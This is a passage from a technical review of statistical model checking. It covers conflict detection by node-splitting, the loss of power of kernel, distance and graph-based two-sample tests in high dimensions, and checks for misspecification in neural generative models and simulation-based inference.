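Whether a conflict shows up can depend on which quantity is compared. In the Polish model, one can test the first two samples against the bounds on D by comparing either D or its components, ρ and πκ. Comparing D gives a p-value below 0.0001. Comparing ρ and πκ separately gives p-values of 0.70 and 0.22, because the bounds restrict only their product. A large ρ is compatible with the bounds if πκ is small, and vice versa. So the analyst has to choose a quantity that can be estimated from the evidence on each side.

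How the evidence is divided can also affect the result of a conflict test. Presanis and colleagues show this with 24 trials of stop-smoking programmes. Some trials compare two programmes directly, and others allow an indirect comparison through a third. In one split, the p-value for the whole network was 0.95. Moving two trials, each with three programmes, to the other side of the split lowered it to 0.23.

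After the move, only one trial on the first side compared group counselling with no intervention. In that trial, 9 of 20 people stopped smoking with counselling and 0 of 20 stopped without it. From this trial, the model estimated that counselling multiplied the odds of stopping by roughly 11,000, with enormous uncertainty. In the first split, the three-programme trials had been on the same side and had lowered the estimate to a believable level.

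A split can detect a conflict only if the conflicting sources are on different sides. Otherwise the conflict can stay hidden, which is known as masking, so one unremarkable result for the whole model is weak evidence that its sources agree. Presanis and colleagues recommend beginning with a split at every node and then leaving out chosen sources. This makes masking less likely but increases the number of tests, which then need a stricter correction for multiple testing.

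### What a split cannot show

A small conflict p-value doesn't indicate which side is wrong, since swapping the two sides gives the same value. In the Polish example, the p-value is equally compatible with three possible explanations: the sample for ρ included too many men who have sex with men, the men in the second sample had more diagnoses than others, or the official counts missed cases.

Another example in the 2013 paper is a model of HIV among women at prenatal clinics, which uses twelve data sources. Two of the sources conflicted with the rest. In one, 12 of 882 women injected drugs, and in the other, 10 of 473 women who injected drugs had HIV. Combined with the overall infection rate, these figures imply that women who inject drugs account for about 59% of infections among women born outside sub-Saharan Africa. The model assumes that all infected women who inject drugs carry serotype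 B of the virus, but only 5 of 31 infected women born outside the region carried it. Either study could be wrong, but so could the assumption about serotype B, which the splits don't flag.

The analyst has to investigate how each source was produced before deciding what to change. Presanis and colleagues list as options excluding a source, adding variation to allow for possible bias, and modelling the bias explicitly. Excluding a source because it disagrees with the majority is risky, since the majority may share an error.

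Node-splitting can't detect a bias that both sides share, because it cancels in the difference. Suppose 14% of adults have the disease, but both surveys interview people at home and miss patients in hospital. The surveys estimate the prevalence at 10% and 10.5%, each with a standard error of 1 percentage point. The conflict p-value is 0.72, and the combined estimate is 10.25% with a standard deviation of 0.71 percentage points. This estimate looks well supported because the surveys agree, but it is more than five standard deviations from the truth. More surveys of the same kind would only narrow the interval around the wrong value. A source with different weaknesses, such as hospital records, could reveal the bias.

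### Score discrepancies

Node-splitting also gives little indication of what kind of change would resolve a conflict. Yang, Nott and Presanis (2025), in *Detecting Conflicts in Evidence Synthesis Models Using Score Discrepancies*, combine it with the prior expansions of Nott, Seah and colleagues to get a more specific answer. They first fit the model to everything except the source under suspicion. This gives posterior draws of the parameters θ₁ that link the source to the rest of the model. For each draw, they hold θ₁ fixed, fit the remaining part of the model to the suspect source, and draw its parameters θ₂. They then compute

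S = d/dα log p(θ₂ | θ₁, α), evaluated at α = α₀

where α relaxes one assumption of the model, as γ did in those expansions. Comparing S with its values for θ₂ drawn from p(θ₂ | θ₁) gives one p-value per draw of θ₁.

These p-values depend on each other because they all come from the same data. Yang and colleagues combine them using either an upper bound that holds under any dependence or the half-Cauchy combination, a weighted sum much like the one in the PIET-C test.

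They compared the method with node-splitting on simulated groups of measurements, in which they moved the mean of some groups away from the rest:

| Simulated conflict | Half-Cauchy | Upper bound | Node-splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 groups, mean set to 15 | 0.020 | 0.062 | 0.057 |
| 1 of 5 groups, mean set to 20 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| 3 of 30 groups, means set to 20 | 0.036 to 0.052 | 0.056 to 0.072 | 0.035 to 0.043 |

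The new method does not clearly do better than node-splitting. The half-Cauchy combination gives a smaller value than node-splitting in the first row of the table, but slightly larger ones in the last. The table reports individual simulated cases, so it doesn't estimate power or false-alarm rates. Yang and colleagues say that node-splitting works well in the five-group example, and that they did not intend the example to show that their method is uniformly better.

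They claim an advantage for models whose separate parts can't estimate their parameters well. In their example, a later wave of the influenza pandemic in the UK, splitting produced posteriors with several peaks. They let α control how much the number of people at each level of severity varies. The intensive-care data for people aged 65 and over showed the strongest sign of conflict, with combined values of 0.034 from the upper bound and 0.058 from the half-Cauchy method.

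For comparison, they simulated two data sets without any conflict. The smallest of the 40 upper-bound values was 0.17, so 0.034 stands out. But seven were below 0.25, which the bound's developers had suggested as a sign of some conflict. The simulated population was also a tenth the size of the real one, which makes the comparison less informative. Nobody knows whether the real intensive-care data were inconsistent with the rest, so this example shows that the method can run where node-splitting struggles, but not that the conflicts it flags are real.

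If the method signals a conflict when α controls the variation, the analyst can estimate α instead of fixing it and see whether the conflict disappears. The method requires a new fit of the suspect part for every draw of θ₁, whereas node-splitting needs only one fit for each side. It also doesn't solve the problem of shared bias. For a normal model with known variances and a flat prior on the overall mean, Yang and colleagues derive formulas for both methods. The data enter each formula only through the difference between one group's average and the average of the others, so an error that shifts every group equally cancels out.

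## How much power do the tests lose in high dimensions?

Most of the checks described so far reduce the data to one number, chosen to detect a specific fault. An analyst without a particular fault in mind may prefer to compare the real and replicated data as a whole. This works well when each observation has a few measurements, but when it has thousands, such as the pixels of an image, random variation in all of them can hide a fault that affects only some.

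### A shifted mean

Suppose a model says that each observation is a list of d independent measurements, all normal with mean 0 and variance 1. In reality the means are not all 0. Together they form a list μ whose length |μ|, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is 0.1. The analyst doesn't know which entries differ from 0, so the test rejects the model if the sample mean x̄ is too long:

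T = n|x̄|²

With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the power depends on d as follows:

| Measurements per observation, d | Power with 1,000 observations | Observations needed for 89% power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 1,000 |
| 10 | 54% | 2,000 |
| 100 | 17% | 4,800 |
| 1,000 | 8% | 13,500 |
| 10,000 | 6% | 41,000 |

If the model is right, each measurement contributes the square of a standard normal variable to T. Such a square has mean 1 and variance 2, so T has mean d and standard deviation √(2d). The shift raises the mean of T by n|μ|², which is 10 whatever d is. The standard deviation is 14 for d = 100 and 141 for d = 10,000, so the same 10 gets harder and harder to see. For reliable detection, n|μ|² has to be about three times √(2d) when d is large, which means

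|μ|² ≈ 3√(2d)/n

The smallest detectable squared length therefore grows as the square root of the dimension.

Detecting the shift is still much easier than estimating it. In the last row of the table, the sample mean is about 0.49 from the true mean, nearly five times the length of μ, so the analyst can tell that the model is wrong but has little idea in which direction.

### Faults of any shape

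A model can also be wrong in ways that leave the mean unchanged. Balakrishnan and Wasserman (2017), in *Hypothesis Testing for High-Dimensional Multinomials*, review how much data it takes to detect any fault at all when each observation falls into one of d categories. They measure the size of a fault by the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the truth give to the same event. They use a minimax criterion, which judges each test by the fault it is worst at detecting. By this criterion, even the best test can detect only distances larger than about

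d^(1/4) / √n

The fourth root is the same as in the length of a detectable mean shift.

A sequence of twenty coin tosses has 2²⁰ possible outcomes, or about a million, all equally likely under a model with a fair coin and independent tosses. Suppose the tosses actually come from a machine that repeats its previous result nine times in ten. Counting repeats detects this machine 99% of the time with a false-alarm rate of 3.2%, so its total variation distance from the model is at least about 0.96. Ignoring constants, a test needs about a thousand such sequences to reliably detect every fault of that size, while counting repeats usually detects this one from a single sequence.

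Runs are far from the worst case, though, because an analyst who had never thought of them could still look for identical sequences. Twenty sequences from the machine contain about two identical pairs on average, compared with about 0.0002 in twenty from a fair coin with independent tosses. The worst faults spread the probability so evenly that identical sequences stay rare.

The requirement is also lower if the model itself concentrates its probability on a few outcomes. Balakrishnan and Wasserman cite a result by Valiant and Valiant that replaces √d, roughly, with

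V = ( Σ p(j)^(2/3) )^(3/2)

where p(j) is the probability the model gives to category j. For the fair coin with independent tosses, V is 1,024. If the model instead says that the coin repeats itself nine times in ten, V is only 72, so the analyst needs about a fourteenth as many sequences to check it.

For continuous data, the analyst has to assume something about the shape of the true density. Otherwise it could differ from the model in spikes so narrow that no finite sample would reveal them, and Balakrishnan and Wasserman note that no test then has useful power against all faults of a given size. The usual assumption is smoothness. Arias-Castro, Pelletier and Saligrama (2016), in *Remember the Curse of Dimensionality*, consider densities on a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, whose smoothness s is roughly the number of derivatives they have. They measure the difference between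 two densities by the L² distance, the square root of the integrated squared difference. With m observations, the smallest distance that any test can reliably detect is of the order

ε = m^(−2s/(4s+d))

The rate follows from the √d rule above. Suppose we divide each side of the cube into κ intervals, which gives κ^d cells, and put a small bump or dent in the density of each cell. A tester who doesn't know which cells have bumps and which have dents faces κ^d unknown quantities, so the smallest detectable squared distance is about √(κ^d)/m. Smaller cells raise this threshold, but smoothness forces their bumps to be shallower, which limits the total distance to about κ^(−s). The hardest case is where the largest distance that smoothness allows equals the smallest detectable distance. This happens at κ = m^(2/(4s+d)), which gives the rate above.

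For a distance of 0.1, which means that the densities typically differ by about 10% if one of them is uniform, the rate implies these sample sizes:

| Dimension d | Bounded slope (s = 1) | Bounded curvature (s = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 | 180 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 320 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 10 million | 32,000 |
| 20 | 10¹² | 10 million |
| 100 | 10⁵² | 10²⁷ |

The table omits constants, which also depend on d, so it shows how fast the requirement grows but not how much data a particular analysis needs.

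A simple test achieves this rate by dividing the cube into κ^d cells, counting the observations from each sample in every cell, and adding up the squared differences between the counts. The sample sizes therefore come from demanding power against every smooth fault, not from poor test design. These faults include patterns of bumps and dents that few real processes would produce.

Arias-Castro and colleagues also give a more intuitive argument. If 10,000 observations are uniform on a 20-dimensional cube, there is a 99% chance that none has every coordinate in the middle half of its range. Two densities that differ only in that central region would then look the same. But the region contains only about one observation in a million, so missing a difference there may do little harm. The minimax result is more worrying because it covers differences spread through the whole cube.

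### Kernel and distance tests

In practice, analysts rarely divide a high-dimensional space into cells. Many use tests based on pairs of observations. A kernel k(x, y) measures how similar two observations are, for example by

k(x, y) = exp( −|x − y|² / 2γ² )

where the bandwidth γ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, compares the average similarity within two samples with the average similarity between them:

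MMD² = E k(X, X′) + E k(Y, Y′) − 2 E k(X, Y)

Here X and X′ come from one distribution, and Y and Y′ come from the other. In a model check, one sample is the real data and the other is replicated data. For a suitable kernel, MMD² is zero only if the distributions are identical. Distance tests, such as those based on the energy distance, are closely related to kernel tests but use distances instead of similarities.

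The analyst sets the alarm threshold by pooling the two samples, randomly reassigning the labels "real" and "replicated" many times, and recomputing the statistic each time. This controls the false-alarm rate if the observations are interchangeable when the model is right. Fitting the model to the same data breaks that condition and can make the check conservative, which reduces its power further.

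The error in estimating MMD² doesn't depend on the dimension, but the theorem behind this result doesn't establish how large MMD² is when the distributions differ, so it doesn't show that tests keep their power in high dimensions. According to *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues, 2014), this theorem is part of the reason many users believed that kernel and distance tests work well in high dimensions.

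Reddi and colleagues also found that earlier simulations had compared dimensions inconsistently. Suppose two normal distributions have variance 1 in every coordinate and one has its mean at the origin. Some researchers had put the other mean at (1, 0, …, 0) and found that power fell quickly with dimension. Others had put it at (1, 1, …, 1), which adds evidence with every coordinate, and found that power hardly fell. Reddi and colleagues call a comparison fair if the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two distributions stays constant as the dimension grows. For these distributions the divergence is half the squared distance between the means, so it stays at 0.5 for the first choice but is d/2 in d dimensions for the second. The comparisons in the table of mean shifts above are fair in this sense, because |μ| is 0.1 throughout.

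They then ran four sets of simulations under this rule:

- Two normal distributions had means one unit apart, and the kernel test used bandwidths ranging from 1 to d.
- Two sharply peaked Laplace distributions also differed by one unit in one coordinate, with bandwidths from 1 to d².
- Two normal distributions differed in the variance of one coordinate, which was 4 in one and 1 in the other.
- A distance test looked for dependence between two sets of normal variables when only four or eight entries of their joint covariance matrix indicated any.

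Power fell with dimension in all four cases, whatever the bandwidth, and removing the bias from the estimates didn't help. A popular rule sets the bandwidth γ to the median distance between observations, which grows as √d. This choice was best for the normal means, but larger bandwidths did better for the Laplace distributions.

For normal distributions with variance 1 in every coordinate, Reddi and colleagues derive the approximation

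MMD² ≈ |μ₁ − μ₂|² / ( γ² (1 + 2/γ²)^(d/2+1) )

If the means are one unit apart and γ = √d, this is about 0.0036 in 100 dimensions and 0.00004 in 10,000. If γ stays at 1, it is about 5 × 10⁻²⁵ in 100 dimensions, because almost every pair of observations has a similarity close to zero.

Power depends on the size of MMD² relative to the random variation in its estimate, so a shrinking MMD² doesn't by itself prove a loss of power. With γ = √d, MMD² falls as 1/d and the random variation as 1/√d, so their ratio falls as 1/√d. The ratio falls at the same rate for the squared length of the sample mean, so in this example the kernel test behaves much like the simplest possible test. Reddi and colleagues don't claim to settle the question in general.

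### When more dimensions help

Power can also rise with dimension if each new coordinate adds evidence. Banerjee and Ghosh (2022), in *On High Dimensional Behaviour of Some Two-Sample Tests Based on Ball Divergence*, study tests that compare the share of each sample inside a ball centered on one observation, with another observation on its surface. They took 50 observations from each of two normal distributions and raised the dimension from 2 to 1,024. Power rose when the means differed by 0.15 in every coordinate, or when the variances were 1 and 1.1 in every coordinate.

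In the first case, the squared distance between the means grows in proportion to d, while the noise grows only as √d. The ball tests' design doesn't explain their power here, because a kernel test and an older distance test had even more.

The second case depends on how distances behave in high dimensions. The distance between two observations is the square root of a sum of d squared differences. For large d, the average distance grows as √d, while the random variation in distance stays at about 1. At 1,024 dimensions, the average distance is about 45.3 within the tighter sample, 47.5 within the wider one and 46.4 between the two. These gaps are as large as the random variation, and they grow with the dimension.

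But when Banerjee and Ghosh held the distance between the means at 2, power gradually fell, as in the fair comparisons of Reddi and colleagues. They also analysed the cases in between, where the means differ by 2/d^β in every coordinate. When β is at most 1/4, the power of their ball test approaches 1 as d grows, provided the sample grows at least as fast as some power of d, however small. When β is between 1/4 and 1/2, a sample that grows faster than d^(4β−1) is enough. At β = 1/2, where the distance is constant, that means a sample that grows faster than d. A test of the mean's length needs a sample that grows only about as fast as √d, by the earlier calculation, so either their condition is stricter than necessary or the ball test needs a larger sample because it is also sensitive to other kinds of difference.

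That sensitivity also has limits. In another example, the first distribution had variance 1 in half of its coordinates and variance 2 in the other half, and the second distribution swapped the two halves. Every coordinate differed, but the ball test performed badly because ordinary distances depend mainly on the sum of the variances, which was the same for both distributions. Versions of the test that added up the absolute differences between coordinates, or other functions of those differences, performed well. *High-dimensional two-sample testing* (2026) reports similar results for newer distance-based tests. In some of its examples, their power approached 100% as the dimension grew while every competing test stayed below 40%, but in others only the versions based on absolute differences did well.

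### Tests based on graphs

Graph-based tests pool the two samples and connect observations that are close together. *A General Asymptotic Framework for Distribution-Free Graph-Based Two-Sample Tests* (Bhattacharya, 2015) describes several ways to do this. The Friedman-Rafsky test uses the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of lines that links all observations. Other tests connect each observation to its K nearest neighbours, or pair up the observations so that the total distance within pairs is as small as possible. If the two distributions differ, observations should mostly connect to others from their own sample, so the usual test concludes that the distributions differ when few connections run between the samples.

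This reasoning fails for the normal distributions with variances 1 and 1.1. At 1,024 dimensions, observations from both samples tend to have their nearest neighbour in the tighter sample. Few connections run from the tighter sample to the wider one, but many run the other way, so the total is close to what identical distributions would produce. In 2017, Chen and Friedman proposed a test that detects this pattern by counting the connections within each sample separately.

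Chen (2026), in *Dimension Changes the Scale-Signal Channel in Nearest-Neighbor Two-Sample Testing*, calculates how much this helps when the dimension d grows in proportion to the logarithm of the total number of observations, N. The test can detect a relative difference in scale of about N^(−1/4) in one dimension, and about N^(−1/2)/d in one of Chen's examples with growing dimension. With a million observations, and ignoring constants, these differences are 0.03 and 0.0003. However, a million observations correspond to only three or four dimensions in that example, so we can infer little about images from this result. For a difference in means, the threshold is N^(−1/4) both in one dimension and when the dimension grows this way.

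Results for a fixed dimension are also mixed. According to *Asymptotic Distribution and Detection Thresholds for Two-Sample Tests Based on Geometric Graphs* (2015), the smallest difference the nearest-neighbour test can detect with N observations is about N^(−1/4) when the dimension d is 8 or less. In higher dimensions, this threshold improves towards N^(−1/2) for some differences but worsens to N^(−2/d) for others. With 10,000 observations in 20 dimensions, N^(−2/d) is 0.4, compared with 0.1 for N^(−1/4). In some cases, the test reports a difference less often when the distributions differ than when they are the same.

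In *Power properties of the two-sample test based on the nearest neighbors graph*, Kanekar (2025) offers a partial remedy, a test that rejects when there are either too few or too many connections between the samples. This removes the gap between the better and worse thresholds. Kanekar also proves that the test gains power if each observation is connected to more neighbours as the sample grows.

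### A known direction

An analyst who knows how the model is likely to fail can avoid most of the loss. For the mean shifts in the table, an analyst who knows the direction of μ can measure only how far x̄ lies along it. This makes the problem one-dimensional, and the power is 89% for every d. If the guessed direction is 60 degrees off, the power is 35%. A direction picked at random in 10,000 dimensions is almost at right angles to μ, so the power is barely above the false-alarm rate.

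Choosing a discrepancy means making such a guess. In the coin example, counting repeats detects runs so quickly because it discards nearly all other information about which of the million possible sequences occurred.

Several papers prove that a test can detect differences of order 1/√N, but the proofs fix the form of the difference while the sample grows. Arias-Castro and colleagues find this hard to justify when both distributions are unknown, and they think it obscures the effect of dimension. They accept that it can make sense when one distribution is known. This is closer to model checking, where the analyst wrote the model and often has an idea of which assumptions are doubtful. But checking for one suspected form of difference gives no assurance about others.

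### Faults in a few coordinates

Suppose instead that only one of the d measurements has a shifted mean, but the analyst doesn't know which. It then makes sense to test each measurement separately and correct for the number of tests. The threshold for the largest test statistic grows only as √(2 log d), because extreme values of a normal variable are rare. With 10,000 measurements, a Bonferroni correction raises the threshold from 1.96 to 4.57 standard errors. Detecting a single shift of 0.1 with 89% power then takes about 3,300 observations, compared with 41,000 for a test based on the squared length.

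Testing the measurements one at a time relies on the fault being concentrated in a few of them. If the same total shift is spread evenly over all 10,000 measurements, each mean moves by only 0.001. With 41,000 observations, the squared-length test still has 89% power, but the one-at-a-time test has about 7%.

Kernel tests involve a similar choice. One can split the MMD into many components and keep only the leading ones, which reduces the noise. *Kernel Two-Sample Testing via Directional Components Analysis* (2025) finds that this increases power if the difference is concentrated in the leading components, but that the test has only trivial power if the difference lies in the discarded components.

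### Data with fewer real dimensions

High-dimensional data often vary in far fewer ways than they have coordinates. A photograph of a rigid object may have a million pixels, but if only the camera's position and the lighting change, a few numbers determine every pixel. Arias-Castro and colleagues show that if both distributions lie on the same surface of dimension d₀, then d₀ replaces d in the minimax rate. Ignoring constants, if d₀ is four and the densities have bounded slope, a test would need 10,000 observations, however many pixels there are.

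The test that counts observations in cells works without knowledge of the surface because most cells are empty, but it requires the right cell size, which depends on d₀ and the smoothness. If these are unknown, the analyst can try a range of cell sizes and correct for the number of tests. With 10,000 observations, this raises the detectable distance by a factor of about three at most.

The assumption that both distributions lie on the same surface is strong for model checking, because a wrong model may well produce data that no real process could, such as images with impossible shadows. Arias-Castro and colleagues leave this case open and suspect that it needs specialised tests.

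With few observations, a test can miss even a large difference between two distributions. *Bellman Contraction under MMD* (2026) compares two distributions on the corners of a cube, arranged like the black and white squares of a checkerboard. They have the same mean but cover different halves of the corners, so someone who knew the colouring could tell them apart by which corners were occupied. With 100 observations from each, none of the kernels the paper tried could detect the difference by dimension 16. Each distribution then covers 32,768 corners, so a sample of 100 has only about a 14% chance of containing two observations from the same corner.

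### Learning what to test

If the analyst doesn't know where to look, an algorithm can search for a difference in one part of the data and test for it in the rest. *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* (2026) lists several such methods. Some choose a kernel that separates the samples well. Others train a classifier to tell the samples apart and check whether it does better than chance on the held-out observations. As in a holdout predictive check, the split controls the false-alarm rate.

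Power depends on whether the search finds the real difference. In the method of *Zero-Flow Two-Sample Tests* (2026), which learns a function from the training data, power depends on how well that function aligns with the true difference. For the mean shifts in the table, suppose the analyst uses 500 of the 1,000 observations to estimate the direction of μ and the other 500 to test for a shift in that direction. For d = 100, the power is about 13%, compared with 17% for the squared-length test on all 1,000. The power is lower because the estimated direction is mostly noise and only half of the data remain for the test.

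Learning helps if the algorithm searches for the right kind of fault. Suppose one of 10,000 measurements has its mean shifted by 0.1, and there are 3,000 observations. A test based on the squared length has only 8% power. If the analyst finds the measurement with the largest shift in one half of the data and tests it in the other half, the power is about 47%. Testing every measurement on all the data, with a Bonferroni correction, gives about 83%, so splitting the data still loses a lot of power. Neural networks can search for much more complicated differences, for which no such simple test exists, but they too work only if their design and training make the fault easy to find.

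Recent papers disagree about whether splitting the data is worthwhile. *DUAL* (2025) learns several different kernels on one half of the data and argues that the gain can outweigh the smaller test sample. *Neural Wasserstein Two-Sample Tests* (2026) combines several learned directions and reports excellent performance despite the split, but says it is unclear whether the loss of sample size can be avoided. *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* avoids the split by fixing its statistics in advance, computing them on the full sample and combining the results, but this gives up the chance to discover an unexpected kind of difference.

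In model checking, the analyst can usually simulate as many replicated data sets as the search needs, so only the real data are scarce. But the search still needs some of the real data, because an algorithm can't learn how reality differs from the model from simulations alone.

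## Can neural models of data be checked for misspecification?

Besides searching for differences between two samples, a neural network can serve as the model of the data, as it does in an image generator. A failed check then counts against the network. In other work, a scientist writes a simulator, for example of an epidemic, and trains a network on its output to approximate the posterior of the simulator's parameters. A failed check could then be due to the simulator or to the network's approximation.

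### Why flexible models pass

Posterior predictive checks are weak at detecting discrepancies that the fit can adjust to, and a network with millions of weights can adjust to many of them. Cademartori (2023), in *Identifiability and Falsifiability*, describes a second problem, which tends to grow as analysts expand a model. The posterior predictive p-value averages over parameter values, so it can look acceptable even when no single parameter value explains the data.

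Suppose two measurements, −10 and 10, are modelled as scattering around the same unknown centre θ, with a scale of 1 and slightly heavier tails than a normal distribution. The posterior has peaks near −10 and 10. If θ is near −10, a new first measurement is often as low as the real one, but the chance that a new second measurement reaches 10 is about one in a billion. If θ is near 10, the reverse is true. Averaged over both peaks, the p-value is about 0.165 for each measurement, which gives no reason to doubt the model. Cademartori recommends plotting the p-value for each posterior draw, which shows the problem immediately.

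The average hides more when the plausible parameter values disagree more about new data. Cademartori measures this disagreement by

average over the posterior of KL( p(y_rep | θ), p(y_rep | y) )

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the first distribution from the second. For normal measurements with one unknown mean, its expected value approaches 0.35 in large samples. If the analyst splits the measurements into two groups with separate means, it approaches 0.69, and with a hundred groups it would approach 35. A redundant parameter adds nothing, for example if the data depend only on the sum of two parameters.

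Cademartori proves a lower bound on the expected disagreement. In large samples, this bound grows roughly as d/log d, where d is the number of parameters. The proof assumes that the model has no redundant parameters and that the posterior is exactly normal given enough replicated data sets. Cademartori only conjectures a similar bound for posteriors that are nearly normal. Neural networks usually violate both assumptions, so the theorem supports the argument about them only by analogy.

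### Why a high likelihood does not make data typical

A large generative model usually has a single set of weights, so developers have no posterior draws to plot. They can instead compute the likelihood of new data, but a high likelihood is not evidence that the data resemble the model's samples.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues made it widely known in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2019) that neural generative models can give higher likelihoods to kinds of data they weren't trained on than to their training data. Models trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to the animals and vehicles.

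A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose an image has 10,000 independent pixels, each normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The log-likelihood of an image is a constant minus half the sum of its squared pixel values. For images drawn from the model, this sum is about 10,000, with a standard deviation of 141. An all-zero image has a sum of 0, so its density is about e⁵⁰⁰⁰ times that of a typical draw, yet the model would almost never produce it. Images with half the usual variance also have a far higher density than typical draws. Similarly, the photographs of house numbers had less contrast than the training images and about the same average colours.

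One remedy is to use the log-likelihood as a discrepancy and flag values that are either too low or too high. Nalisnick and colleagues proposed a test of this kind later in 2019. It would detect the blank image but miss a uniform grey image in which every pixel equals 1, because the sum of squares is then exactly 10,000 and the likelihood is typical.

Ren and colleagues, also in 2019, divided the likelihood by that of a second model trained on corrupted images, so that background features would largely cancel. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, attributed the failures more to errors in the estimated densities. A perfect model of animal and vehicle photographs would give house numbers almost no probability, so the 2019 generators must also have been inaccurate. Zhang and colleagues also showed that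 no method is guaranteed to beat chance without assumptions about which unfamiliar data matter.

### The aggregated posterior predictive check

Many generators turn a short list of hidden numbers z, called latent variables, into data. In a variational autoencoder (VAE), a decoder network produces data from z, and an encoder network approximates the posterior of z for a given observation. Training usually assumes a standard normal prior for z. But the encodings of real data often don't follow this prior, so decoding z drawn from the prior can produce unrealistic data. Developers therefore often fit a second distribution to the encodings and draw z from that, as in the latent diffusion models used for images.

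Dutta and Moran (2026), in *Aggregated Posterior Predictive Checks for Generative Modeling*, introduced a check for this two-stage procedure. The aggregated posterior is the average of the posteriors p(z | x) over the real data x. Earlier work compared it with the prior, in order to find out whether the prior was wrong. Dutta and Moran accept that the prior may be wrong and ask whether draws from the aggregated posterior lead to realistic data. The analyst divides the data into three parts, X_train, X_agg and X_new, and then proceeds as follows:

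1. Fit the encoder and decoder to X_train.
2. Estimate the aggregated posterior from X_agg. The simplest way is to pick an observation from X_agg at random and draw z from its posterior. Alternatively, fit a diffusion model or another density to the encodings.
3. Draw new values of z from this estimate and decode them into a replicated data set of the same size as X_new. Repeat this many times.
4. The p-value is the share of replicated data sets whose discrepancy is at least as large as that of X_new.

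This is a holdout check with a different source of replicated data. Dutta and Moran's theory covers discrepancies that are averages of some function h(x) over the data. In large samples, the p-value behaves like

p ≈ 1 − Φ( Z/s + b ), with b = √N_new (ν₀ − ν)/τ

where Z is a standard normal variable, N_new is the number of held-out observations, and ν₀ and ν are the averages of h under the true process and the generator. The standard deviation of h is τ under the generator, and s is τ divided by the true standard deviation. The p-value is calibrated if b approaches 0 and s approaches 1.

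The gap between ν₀ and ν can have four causes: a wrong model, an inaccurate encoder, errors in the estimated weights, and the limited size of X_agg. The last two shrink with more data, but they become negligible only if X_new is small compared with the other two parts of the data. Suppose the limited size of X_agg is the only cause present and h is the observation itself. If X_new and X_agg are equally large, a two-sided test at the 5% level raises a false alarm about 17% of the time. If X_agg is five times as large as X_new, the rate is about 7%.

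Dutta and Moran first tried the check on probabilistic principal component analysis, a linear model with a normal prior for z. They generated 500 data sets in which ten measurements depended on two latent variables, with little noise. When the latent variables were normal, the p-values were approximately uniform whether z came from the prior or from the aggregated posterior. When the latent variables formed two clusters, replicated data from the prior almost always failed the check, while the p-values for the aggregated posterior stayed approximately uniform. Their proof for the case where the prior is wrong requires that the measurements determine the latent variables almost exactly, which happens when the number of measurements grows and each latent variable affects many of them.

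The results for VAEs were less clear. On simulated, very heavy-tailed data, with and without clusters, drawing from the aggregated posterior worked better than drawing from the normal prior and about as well as VAEs with more elaborate priors. But the p-values had peaks near 0 and 1. Dutta and Moran used 10,000 observations each for X_train and X_agg and 2,000 for X_new, so the limited size of X_agg alone would produce some excess extreme p-values. They could not tell how much of the remaining excess came from the model rather than from training or the encoder.

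They also used two real data sets: daily returns of two American stock indices and images of handwritten digits. For both, the p-values were consistent with a uniform distribution when z came directly from encoded observations. When a diffusion model generated z, the p-values for the returns were not uniform, possibly because the model smoothed the distribution too much. The trials resampled the same data with replacement, so an observation could appear in more than one of the three parts. The discrepancy for the digits measured how strongly each image resembled the average image of its closest digit, so a generator that never produced an 8 might still have passed.

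Passing the check also doesn't show that the generator can produce anything new. If the decoder exactly reversed the encoder, the replicated data would be copies of observations in X_agg and would look realistic by any discrepancy of this kind. Dutta and Moran give this as an example of how the check can be calibrated even when the prior is wrong.

### When real data do not resemble the simulations

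In the second use of networks, the scientist can run the simulator but can't calculate its likelihood. Deistler, Boelts and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation-Based Inference*, describe the most direct solution, neural posterior estimation. The analyst draws parameter values from the prior, runs the simulator for each, and trains a network q(θ | x) to minimise the average of

−log q(θ | x)

over the resulting pairs of parameters and data. The trained network can then return an approximate posterior for a new data set, often within milliseconds.

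Training corrects errors only on data that the simulator produces. Consider the earlier model in which ten measurements have a standard deviation of 1 and their mean has a normal prior with variance 1. The exact posterior mean is 10/11 of the sample mean, however spread out the measurements are. Suppose a network outputs this value plus a tenth of the difference between the sample standard deviation and 0.97, its usual value in the simulations. The difference is typically about 0.23 in the simulations, so this error raises the average loss by only 0.003. But if the real measurements have a standard deviation of 10, the network's estimate is too high by 0.9, or three posterior standard deviations. A network that subtracted the same amount instead of adding it would have the same average loss, but its estimate would be too low by three posterior standard deviations.

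This could explain why the networks in the galaxy-clustering analysis gave different results for the real observation despite performing equally well in training. *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation* (Chatha, Bu and Zelner, 2026) points out that exact Bayesian computation converges on the closest distribution the model allows. Nobody has proved anything similar for neural posterior estimation.

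### Detecting unfamiliar data

Deistler and colleagues suggest starting with plots that show whether each summary of the real data lies within the range of the simulations. These plots can miss a combination of values that the simulator would not produce, even though each value is ordinary on its own. Suppose two summaries each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the simulations, with a correlation of 0.95. Real values of 1.5 and −1.5 are unremarkable separately, but their difference of 3 is about 9.5 standard deviations from the mean difference in the simulations.

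A second option uses a summary network, which compresses each data set to a few numbers for the inference network. Schmitt and colleagues train the two networks together and measure the distance between summaries of the real and simulated data with the maximum mean discrepancy. Chatha and colleagues object that this estimate is noisy unless there are many independent data sets, and a pandemic or a galaxy survey usually provides only one.

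Having more real data sets can make misspecification much easier to detect. As an idealised case, suppose the network produces two independent summaries, both standard normal for simulated data, and the real process shifts the mean of one by 2. A test of the distance from the centre, with a false-alarm rate of 5%, detects the shift 42% of the time with one real data set and 99% with five.

Chatha and colleagues propose neural evidence estimation, which trains a network to estimate p(x), the prior predictive density of the data. The network is a normalizing flow, a chain of reversible transformations that turns complicated data into normal noise and so allows the density to be calculated. The analyst simulates M further data sets and computes

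p = (1/M) × (number of simulated data sets with a lower estimated density than the real one)

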